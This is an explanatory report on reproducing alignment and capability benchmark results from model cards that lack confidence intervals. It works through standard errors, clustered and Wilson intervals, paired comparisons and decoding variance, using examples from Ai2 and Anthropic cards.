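# Reproducibility of alignment results reported in model cards without confidence intervals

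## What the results table on a model card claims

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Post-training, or alignment training, then trains it to follow instructions and human preferences. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, describes a typical post-training sequence of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

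Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method for preference tuning. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as a reference, which discourages the new model from drifting far from the old one. The weights saved at any point in training are called a checkpoint, and the developer releases one checkpoint.

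A checkpoint usually comes with a model card, a document that states the model's use, training and measured performance. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one or two pages. Besides scores, they asked developers to explain their "approaches to uncertainty and variability", such as standard deviations and confidence intervals, along with the procedure behind them (an average of five runs, for example). Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, includes 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges built by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. The model card template in AllenNLP, an older Ai2 software library, has a field for the same information.

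Developers of large models often call a longer model card a system card, but they don't strictly distinguish the two terms. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic replaced one term with the other on a page of its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6. The changelog lists this edit along with a correction to a benchmark score, from 70.7% to 70.6%. Anthropic thought a tenth of a point was worth correcting, which suggests that people read these tables closely.

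### Two cards from 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a model card's main table gives one score for each model on each benchmark. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid Instruct DPO* is a good example for an open model, a 7-billion-parameter one that anyone can download from Hugging Face, a public model repository. The model's paper, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), reports that the DPO stage was a single pass over 259,922 training instances on 32 GPUs.

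The card's headline table has twenty rows and eleven models. Two of its columns hold the same model before and after DPO, and some of those rows look like this:

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 25.6 | 56.3 | +30.7 |
| BigBenchHard | 47.3 | 57.3 | +10.0 |
| MATH | 66.7 | 72.9 | +6.2 |
| MMLU | 71.9 | 73.6 | +1.7 |
| MBPP+ | 55.3 | 56.9 | +1.6 |
| GPQA | 36.8 | 38.0 | +1.2 |
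| LiveCodeBench v3 | 21.3 | 22.0 | +0.7 |
| IFEval | 81.5 | 80.5 | −1.0 |

A rise of thirty points on AlpacaEval 2 is far too large to be due to chance, though whether it means better answers depends on the judge. The five rows at the bottom are harder to interpret. DPO may have made the model slightly better at science questions and slightly worse at following instructions, or both differences might vanish in another run.

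Ai2 states its settings on the card (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and a limit of 32,768 tokens) but gives no question counts, numbers of runs or confidence intervals. The AIME mathematics competition has 30 problems a year, so one attempt at each can yield 6.7% or 10.0% but not the 10.1% that Ai2 reports for AIME 2024. Ai2 must have averaged several attempts, but the card doesn't give the number. The row label "GPQA" is also ambiguous, because that benchmark has a main set of 448 questions and a harder subset, GPQA Diamond, of 198.

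The table is also easy to misread because five rows, including the safety row, have nine entries for eleven columns. In the tool-use and safety rows, the nine entries are the same as those in Ai2's *Olmo 3 7B Instruct DPO*, the predecessor model's card. Anyone who counts columns from the left will attribute Olmo 3's safety score of 90.2 to Olmo Hybrid.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. Its summary table of capabilities has one number per cell, or two where a row reports two variants, with no confidence intervals. The best score in each row is in bold. According to a note below the table, scores are by default averaged over five trials at maximum reasoning effort with default sampling settings. Competitors' scores come from their own cards or from public leaderboards.

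In the pages after the table, Anthropic gives task counts for many of the benchmarks, including 2,500 questions for Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions across dozens of subjects), 300 problems for SWE-bench Multilingual (software repairs in nine programming languages) and 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical work at a command line). Readers can use these counts to convert score differences into numbers of tasks. Fable 5.1 leads its predecessor by 1.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, or 30 questions. It trails Claude Opus 5 by 0.4 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, or about one problem, but the table still shows Opus 5's score in bold.

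For two rows, Anthropic also gives a standard error, the standard deviation of an estimate over imagined repetitions of the measurement. It is 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks. Elsewhere in the document, charts of the model's behaviour under automated auditing include 95% intervals. Anthropic can clearly compute these intervals, but the summary table, the part people are most likely to quote, does not include them.

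### Answers a program can check, and answers a judge must rate

Most rows in Ai2's table are academic benchmarks, whose answers software can check. Chat benchmarks pose open requests with no single right answer, so their makers use a judge, which is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Seven benchmarks recur in the literature on preference-tuned models.

| Benchmark | Size | Content | Scoring |
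|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 questions | Multiple choice in 57 subjects | Match with the correct option |
| GSM8K | 1,319 questions | Grade-school word problems | Match with the final number |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 questions | Multiple choice in graduate-level science | Match with the correct option |
| IFEval | 541 prompts | Instructions such as a minimum word count | A program tests each instruction |
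| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | Open requests | A judge gives 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 prompts | Open requests | A judge compares the answer with a reference model's |
| Arena-Hard | 500 prompts (first version) | Difficult requests from real users | A judge compares the answer with a baseline model's |

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different numbers of questions. For OLMo 2, Ai2 reported GSM8K results on 1,119 held-out questions only, so its score and another laboratory's may be based on different sets. The line between benchmarks scored against reference answers and those scored by a model is also not sharp. Humanity's Last Exam has reference answers, but Anthropic used an older Claude model to decide whether each response matched them.

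Several of these benchmarks are still in use. Ai2's 2026 card has rows for MMLU, GPQA, IFEval and AlpacaEval 2, and *On-Policy Self-Training* (October 2026), a paper on training models on their own outputs, reports MMLU, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard appear in neither of the two cards. The largest developers have moved further away from the older benchmarks. The contents of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 system card still listed GPQA Diamond in November 2025. The September 2026 contents keep a multilingual version of MMLU but drop GPQA Diamond, presumably because the newest models had little left to gain on it. Many of the replacements consist of a small number of long practical tasks. A score on 66 tasks is much less precise than a score on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, so the move to harder benchmarks has made missing intervals matter more.

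### What can move a score when the model is no better

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post on the site of the machine-learning conference ICLR, criticizes evaluation pipelines that treat language models as deterministic functions even though chance enters at many points, and argues that the statistical remedies already exist. Five sources of variation matter when comparing two cells of a headline table.

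- The questions. A benchmark is a sample from all the questions its makers could have written, and another sample would have suited one model a little better and its rival a little worse. On GPQA Diamond a single question is worth half a point.
- The decoding. Decoding settings are the rules for turning token probabilities into text. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, top-p cuts off the unlikeliest tokens, and a length limit ends the answer. At temperatures above zero the software draws each token at random. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and another sampling seed produces other answers.
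- The judge. A judge may reach another verdict on a second reading, and a different judge may be stricter throughout. Anthropic, which had to replace the original judge for a research benchmark with the name DRACO, warns that the choice of judge can shift scores there by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of systems holds.
- The harness. This is the software that builds the prompts, runs the model, extracts its answers and scores them. For ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which a model must rebuild a program, Anthropic dropped 34 tasks with unreliable tests and lifted the six-hour time limit. Both decisions are defensible. They also mean that nobody should set its 87.6% beside a score from the original configuration.
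- The training seed. It fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data and the initial values of new weights. Training again with another seed gives a different checkpoint, with somewhat different scores.

Decoding alone can produce differences as large as some in Ai2's table. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, during the development of Olmo 3, the team ran each evaluation three times on 14 models. The standard deviation between runs of one model averaged 1.48 points on GPQA. The card for Olmo Hybrid shows a gain of 1.2 points on GPQA after DPO. The 14 were reasoning models, which write long answers and may vary more than an instruction-tuned model does, so the figure doesn't transfer exactly, but it is large enough to make the 1.2-point gain doubtful.

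### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Calling such a result reproducible could mean that the same outputs get the same score when they are scored again. A scoring program should give saved answers exactly the same score each time, but a judge may not, which is why Anthropic had its judge grade every DRACO response five times and reported the mean.

In a more demanding sense, a result is reproducible if the same checkpoint gets about the same score when it is evaluated again and writes fresh answers. Anthropic measured Claude Fable 5 at 24.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while the public leaderboard lists the same model at 21.4%. Anthropic attributes the 3.3-point difference to expected noise, which is reasonable given a standard error of about four points. In a headline table, the same difference between two different models would look like a ranking.

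In the most demanding sense, reproducibility means that training again with the same recipe produces a model with about the same score. *On-Policy Self-Training* tested this on a small scale by repeating its training on Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, with three seeds. The standard deviation across the three resulting models was at most 1.2 points on any benchmark, though three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Where the evaluation samples the model's answers, this figure includes sampling noise as well as differences between training runs, because each retrained model is evaluated separately.

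Readers can easily mistake evidence for one sense of reproducibility for evidence of another, because all of it is reported as a number after a ± sign. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, is unusually clear about which sense it means. It gives standard deviations for its main results, between 0.5 and 5.6 points depending on the model, and states that they come from repeated evaluations of fixed checkpoints and "do not estimate independent training-seed variance", as many readers would otherwise have assumed they did.

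What outsiders can try to reproduce depends on what the developer releases. Ai2 publishes its training code, data and checkpoints, so another group with enough GPUs could repeat the DPO stage. Anthropic trains on a proprietary mix of data, so outsiders can rerun evaluations of Fable 5.1 but can't retrain it.

### Checkpoint claims and method claims

The same pair of scores in a results table can express two different claims. A checkpoint claim is that one released model scores higher than another. "Olmo Hybrid scores higher on GPQA after DPO than before" is a claim of this kind, about two files on Hugging Face. A method claim is that one training method produces higher-scoring models than another, such as "DPO improves performance on GPQA", which also covers models that nobody has trained yet.

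To support a checkpoint claim, a developer has to deal with the questions, the decoding, the harness and, on chat benchmarks, the judge. The training seed drops out: the two files are what they are, and somebody who only wants to know which to download has no reason to care whether another training run would have turned out differently. (The claim does have to be about the weights, though. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights and differ in their safeguards, yet Anthropic measured 55.8% for one and 60.9% for the other on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Whatever mixture of safeguards and chance produced those five points, better training did not.)

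A claim about a method needs all of that plus repeated training runs. Ai2 presents Olmo Hybrid as evidence for architectures that combine the standard transformer design with recurrent layers, and claims on the model card that it was roughly twice as data-efficient as Olmo 3 during pretraining. The post-training table is weak evidence for the architecture. Among the DPO checkpoints, Olmo Hybrid leads Olmo 3 by 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.5 on MMLU, while Olmo 3 leads by 12 on BigBenchHard and 6.7 on MATH. These gaps probably reflect real differences between the two checkpoints, but with only one checkpoint per recipe, we can't tell how much of each gap comes from the architecture and how much from the luck of a particular training run.

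## Calculating the error that comes from the choice of questions

The choice of questions is the easiest source of variation for outsiders to estimate, because a first estimate requires only the score and the number of questions. Anthropic asked in *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) whether a model that beats another on a benchmark is really better or just got lucky with the questions. The post accompanied a paper by an Anthropic researcher, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, hypothetical set of similar questions. The benchmark score is an estimate of the model's unobservable accuracy over that whole set. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true accuracy.

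### From a score to an interval

Suppose a program marks each answer 1 or 0, and the model would get a fraction $p$ of the whole stock right. On one random question its score is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The mean is $p$, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent quantities add up, so the total over $n$ questions has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get an accuracy divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error is the square root:

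$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Since $p$ is unknown, we use the observed accuracy in its place. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores closely follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. On GSM8K, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/1319}$, or 1.1 points, and a 95% confidence interval of ±2.2 points.

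| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 70% | 0.39 | ±0.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 80% | 1.10 | ±2.2 |
| IFEval | 541 | 80% | 1.72 | ±3.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 50% | 2.24 | ±4.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 60% | 3.48 | ±6.8 |

The width of the 95% confidence interval is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions, so halving the interval takes four times as many questions. The accuracy $p$ matters less. Because $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50%, the half-width is at most $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, whatever the score. For a single attempt at the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, that maximum is 12 points.

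The right $n$ is the number of questions the developer ran. With the 1,119 GSM8K questions that Ai2 used for OLMo 2, the interval grows to ±2.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists about 16,000 questions for MMLU, presumably because it includes the practice questions, but the larger count only narrows the interval from ±0.76 to ±0.71.

The formula is exact only for answers that are right or wrong. For partial credit, one has to compute the variance from the individual question scores, and it is usually smaller. Miller notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used $p(1-p)/n$ even for fractional scores, which made some intervals too wide. If the judge can award ties, the Arena-Hard figure above is an upper limit for the same reason. The formula doesn't apply to MT-Bench, which uses marks from 1 to 10, and a reader who has only the average mark can't compute an interval.

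With one sampled answer per question, this standard error already includes the randomness of decoding, because a lucky draw changes a 0 into a 1 just as an easy question does. (Averaging several answers per question removes some of it.)

### Questions that come in groups

The derivation above assumes that the questions are independent. Reading-comprehension benchmarks violate this assumption because they ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of them wrong. Translated benchmarks also violate it because they repeat the same problem in many languages. If a model gets a group of ten questions either all right or all wrong, the group provides about as much information as one question.

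Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. Take every pair of questions within a group, and multiply the amounts by which their two scores differ from the overall mean. If the model tends to get both right or both wrong, these products are mostly positive, and their sum increases the standard error:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{i<j} r_{g,i}\,r_{g,j}}$$

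Here $r_{g,i}$ is the difference between the score on question $i$ in group $g$ and the overall mean, and the sum includes each pair once. If scores within a group are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If scores within a group are always the same and the groups are of equal size, each group counts as one question.

Miller applied the correction to real results from Anthropic's models. The last column below shows how many independent questions would be equally informative, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

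| Benchmark | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 questions on 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 250 problems in 10 languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP is slightly less informative than GSM8K would be if all of GSM8K's questions were independent, even though its question count makes it look like one of the most precise benchmarks in use. RACE-H has fewer questions per passage, so it barely needs the correction for shared passages. The correction can therefore be anything from negligible to the largest in the calculation, and you can't determine its size from the question count alone.

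A reader without the results for individual questions can still estimate a range for this error. For a score of 75% on MGSM, the ordinary formula gives ±1.7 points, and treating each of the 250 problems as a single question gives the worst case, ±5.4. Miller's measured value is equivalent to ±3.2. The multilingual version of MMLU in Anthropic's recent system cards presumably needs the same calculation, because its questions recur in several languages.

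### Benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions

The bell curve is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the benchmark gets smaller. A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval has zero width around 100%. For a score of 28 out of 30, which is roughly a strong result on one year's AIME problems, the interval runs from 84.4% to 102.3%.

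Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) miss the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. Because they knew the true accuracies, they could count how many intervals contained them. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller benchmarks. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that recomputes the score on many random resamples of the questions, also did poorly.

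Two other methods stayed close to the promised coverage. The Wilson interval comes from working out which true accuracies would make the observed score unsurprising, with the standard error computed at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed one. With $z = 1.96$ and observed accuracy $\hat{p}$, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

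The Bayesian interval is based on a prior in which every accuracy is equally likely. After $S$ correct answers out of $n$, the accuracy has a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 83.9% to 99.9%. For 28 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 78.7% to 98.2%. The Clopper-Pearson, or exact, interval also avoids missing the true accuracy too often, but it is wider than necessary.

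How much this matters depends on the accuracy as well as the number of questions. For 60% on GPQA Diamond, the ordinary interval (53.2% to 66.8%) and the Wilson interval (53.0% to 66.6%) are nearly identical. Intervals with 92.5% coverage are about a tenth too narrow, while ignoring clustering can make them three times too narrow. The main reason to switch to the Wilson interval is that doing so has no downside. Bowyer and colleagues set no minimum number of questions for using the bell curve, arguing that a safe size is hard to know in advance and that the better methods are no worse on large benchmarks.

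In their simulations with grouped questions and few groups, even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the right coverage. They also warn against relying on the total size of a benchmark made up of many different subtasks, because each subtask may be small.

### Two models on the same questions

A model card reader usually wants to know about a difference. If two scores came from separate sets of questions, their variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be

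$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}.$$

If two models score 81.5% and 80.0% on GSM8K, they differ by 20 questions. The formula gives this 1.5-point gap an interval of ±3.0 points, so the gap could easily be luck. People often check instead whether the two models' own intervals overlap. This test is stricter, because intervals like these stop overlapping only when the gap reaches about 4.3 points.

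But both models answered the same questions. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy ones, both scores go up and the gap hardly moves. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the difference question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the gap. All the evidence is in the discordant questions, the ones that only one model gets right. Write $b$ for the number that only model A gets right, $c$ for the number that only model B gets right, $d = (b+c)/n$ for the discordant share and $\delta = (b-c)/n$ for the gap. The difference on a question is 1, 0 or −1, its variance is $d - \delta^2$, and so

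$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

Whether the 1.5-point gap could be chance depends on how often the two models differ in correctness, which can't be determined from the two scores in the table. If they differ on 10% of the questions, the 132 discordant questions split 76 to 56. The interval is ±1.7 points, so the gap could still be chance. If they differ on 5%, the 66 discordant questions split 43 to 23. The interval shrinks to ±1.2 points, and the gap is larger than that.

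The exact McNemar test is a common way to make the same comparison. If neither model is better, each discordant question is equally likely to favor either one. The test, as *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) defines it, gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. By convention, a result is significant if that probability is below 5%. The probability is about 10% for the 76–56 split and 2% for the 43–23 split.

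In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) collected question-level results from Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard. The results show how much real models differ, and they cover five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, plus the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. The intervals below come from applying the formulas above to Kotawala's counts.

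| Benchmark | Comparison | Gap | Discordant share | Unpaired interval | Paired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Gemma-7B over Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 5.4% | ±1.06 | ±0.46 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3-8B-Instruct over Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 12.3% | ±3.97 | ±2.00 |
| MMLU-Pro | Homer-Qwen2.5-72B over ultiima-72B-v1.5 | 0.91 | 4.9% | ±1.23 | ±0.40 |
| MMLU-Pro | ultiima-72B-v1.5 over Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 | 12.2% | ±1.24 | ±0.62 |
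| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-72B over QwentileSwap | 0.22 | 20.2% | ±1.24 | ±0.80 |

On MMLU-Pro, gaps of about 0.9 points that look like noise in an unpaired comparison are clear in a paired one. The ARC-Challenge row is the most relevant to this report because it compares a model before and after post-training. Its gap of 1.54 points could easily be due to chance, even after pairing. The HellaSwag gap is borderline, with a p-value of 4.9% from the approximate version of McNemar's test and 5.4% from the exact version. I wouldn't rely on a result that depends on which version is used.

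Across the 40 pairs of smaller models, pairing reduced the variance of the difference by a median factor of 2.15. In seven of those pairs, the two models scored within two points of each other, and even with pairing, none of those gaps was significant under the exact test.

### What a reader can work out without question-level results

Pairing requires each checkpoint's result on every question, which developers seldom publish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used average scores because many benchmarks lacked question-level data, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for making such releases mandatory. If the models are open, a reader can run both checkpoints to get these results. Otherwise, the two scores and the number of questions are still enough to settle some cases.

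A gap that exceeds the unpaired interval almost certainly exceeds the paired one too, because models tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes the paired interval narrower. (If two models' mistakes never overlapped, the paired interval in the GSM8K example would be ±3.3, slightly wider than the unpaired one, but that isn't a realistic expectation for two language models.) Ai2's card for Olmo Hybrid reports a rise of 1.7 points on MMLU after DPO. The unpaired interval is ±1.0 if Ai2 ran the full set, so the rise is probably more than luck with the questions. The card also reports a fall of 1.0 on IFEval, where the unpaired interval is ±4.7, and a rise of 1.2 on GPQA, where it is ±6.3 or ±9.5, depending on which version of the benchmark Ai2 used. Both changes are smaller than their intervals, so the card doesn't provide enough evidence to tell whether they are more than luck.

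Some gaps are too small to be significant under any pattern of answers. A gap of $k$ questions is most significant when only $k$ questions are discordant and all of them favour the same model. The probability of this happening by chance is the same as that of $k$ coin tosses all landing on the same side, $2 \times (1/2)^k$, which is 6.3% for five questions and 3.1% for six. With one answer per question, a lead of five questions or fewer therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level. This rules out every gap below 3 points on GPQA Diamond, but only gaps below about half a point on GSM8K.

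Most gaps of one or two points lie in between, and for these it helps to calculate how few discordant questions there must be for the lead to pass the significance test. A lead of $k$ questions passes if the number of discordant questions is below roughly $k^2/4$. For the 20-question lead on GSM8K, this limit is about 100 questions, or just under 8% of the benchmark. The reader can then judge whether two models plausibly differ on so few questions.

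*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) provides a default estimate based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For right-or-wrong questions, this implies a discordant share (the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right) of about $p(1-p)$, or 16% for models near 80% accuracy. The paired interval on GSM8K would then be ±2.2 points, so the 1.5-point gap would not be statistically significant.

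The rule fits some of Kotawala's counts much better than others. On Winogrande, a benchmark of ambiguous pronouns, it predicts a discordant share of 17 to 18% for the closest pairs, and the actual values lie between 14 and 19%. On HellaSwag it predicts 15%, but the actual share is 5.4%. For two MMLU-Pro models that appear, from their names, to be variants of each other, it predicts 21%, but the actual share is 0.4%. The rule is therefore a reasonable default for unrelated models but can be far too cautious for close relatives. Checkpoints before and after DPO are close relatives, so the rule may be unreliable for the comparison where a card's readers would most like a default.

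For benchmarks with only a few dozen questions, Bowyer and colleagues suggest replacing the unpaired interval with one that needs only the two scores. It is calculated by drawing a few thousand random values from each model's Beta distribution, subtracting one set from the other, and taking the middle 95% of the differences. When question-level results are available, they prefer a paired Bayesian version, and they found that the other paired methods they tried gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks.

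### Does a fixed benchmark have any sampling error?

Everyone who runs GPQA Diamond runs the same 198 questions, so one could object that a score needs no error for the choice of questions. Kotawala agrees, unless the questions stand for a wider population. If they don't, the gap on these particular items is a fixed quantity and there is nothing to test.

The objection applies to claims about a model's accuracy on the questions in the set, but not to claims about its accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026. The intervals in this section are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the only randomness left is in the model's answers, but they are valid for generalized accuracy. NIST compared both kinds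 of interval on results from 22 models and points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Wang gives an example that I find decisive for most uses of a headline table. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically, one gets 50 right and the other 52, and which ones they get right is a matter of luck. Rerunning the benchmark would reproduce the two-question lead every time. But that lead wouldn't be a reason to expect the second model to do better on the next 100 questions, since the number of correct answers varies by about five from one such set to another.

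Wang accepts that sometimes only the specific questions matter, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions, or when a model solves an important open problem. Model cards rarely contain claims that are only about specific questions. A developer who lists GPQA Diamond under science, or uses it to say that post-training improved reasoning, is making a claim about a skill, so the comparison should include the error from the choice of questions.

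The objection does expose a real weakness, because the larger stock of questions is imaginary. Benchmark makers select and filter their questions instead of drawing them at random. The interval covers the variation in scores that would come from drawing other questions of the same kind. It doesn't measure how closely such questions resemble a user's own work, and it is probably too narrow to describe the uncertainty about performance on that work.

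Subjects, like questions, can be treated as a fixed set or as a sample. Kotawala recalculated the MMLU-Pro comparisons with the questions grouped by the benchmark's 14 subjects. For one pair of models with a gap of 6.6 points, the advantage was so concentrated in certain subjects that the variance of the difference rose by a factor of 31.5, which makes the interval more than five times as wide. For the median pair, the variance rose by a factor of 1.88. This correction is right for a claim about academic subjects in general, but it isn't needed for a claim about these 14 subjects in these proportions.

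A standard error on a model card may refer to accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on the wider set of questions they represent, and developers don't always say which. Anthropic reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. At the reported accuracies of 55.8% and 60.9%, a single attempt at each of the 66 tasks would give a standard error of about 6 points. Averaging five attempts per task, Anthropic's default, could cut the variance to a fifth at best, and the standard error to 2.7 points. The reported standard errors are smaller, so unless Anthropic ran many more attempts on this benchmark, they must measure only how much the score varies on these 66 tasks, not how much it would change with 66 others.

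## Repeating the evaluation under stated decoding settings

Running the same benchmark twice on a checkpoint will usually produce two different scores, because most evaluations sample tokens randomly. Anyone who can run the model can measure this variation by repeating the evaluation and changing only the seed. How much the score varies depends on the decoding settings, so outsiders can repeat a developer's evaluation only if the developer has stated those settings.

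### How the settings produce an answer

At each step, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, using the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose only four tokens are plausible at temperature 1, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. At temperature 0.6, the setting on Ai2's card for Olmo Hybrid, they become about 63%, 27%, 8.5% and 1.4%. Top-p then keeps the likeliest tokens until their total reaches a threshold, which is 0.95 on the same card. The top two tokens add up to 90% and the third brings the total to nearly 99%, so the software drops the fourth and rescales the other three to 64%, 27% and 9%. It draws one at random with those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the next position, and the process repeats until the model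 produces an end marker or reaches the length limit. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the likeliest token every time (greedy decoding).

The length limit matters most for reasoning models, because an answer cut off mid-reasoning has no result to score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that shorter limits lowered mathematics scores, and that answers close to a limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. They also found that the published scores of 21 reasoning models were produced with limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and 1 to 64 answers per question.

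Some models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-focused model family, reports that the 3.7-billion-parameter model scored 68% on a test of long documents at high reasoning effort and 19% at low effort, with the same weights.

Under any fixed decoding settings, the model has some probability of answering a given question correctly. If that probability is 70%, a single run still records either a 1 or a 0. A one-run benchmark score is the average of these results across all questions. Another run would sample every answer again and could produce a different score.

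### Separating the two kinds of luck

Miller writes the score on question $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the average score the model would get over endless attempts at that question and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of this particular attempt. The variance of a benchmark score then splits into two parts. If the model answers each of $n$ questions $K$ times and the developer averages the results, it is

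$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

The between-question variance, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$, measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model, and more attempts do not reduce it. The within-question variance, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$, is the average variance of repeated attempts at the same question, and averaging over $K$ attempts per question divides its contribution by $K$.

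Miller works through a case in which the probabilities $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-question part is then 1/12 and the within-question part is 1/6, so decoding accounts for two thirds of the variance of a single run. Two answers per question remove a third of the total variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths. For a benchmark the size of GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, this gives the following errors in points:

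| Answers per question | Standard deviation when the evaluation is repeated | Standard error including the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.1 |

The middle column shows what a developer observes by rerunning the whole evaluation, and it falls to zero with enough answers. The right-hand column never falls below 2.1 points, because the benchmark still has only 198 questions.

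Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent results. With ten answers to each of 198 questions, the standard error should be calculated from the 198 per-question averages, which gives 2.2 points in this example. Applying the ordinary formula to all 1,980 answers would give only 1.1 points.

Repetition helps more when comparing two similar checkpoints. A paired comparison cancels the question difficulty that the two models share, but the random variation in each answer is independent, so it stays in the difference. Suppose two checkpoints have the same probability of a correct answer on every question, with the probabilities spread evenly as before. With one answer per question, the paired standard error on 198 questions is 4.1 points, all of it from decoding. With ten answers per question, it falls to 1.3 points. Real checkpoints before and after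 DPO won't be identical, but decoding probably contributes much of the noise when a developer compares them.

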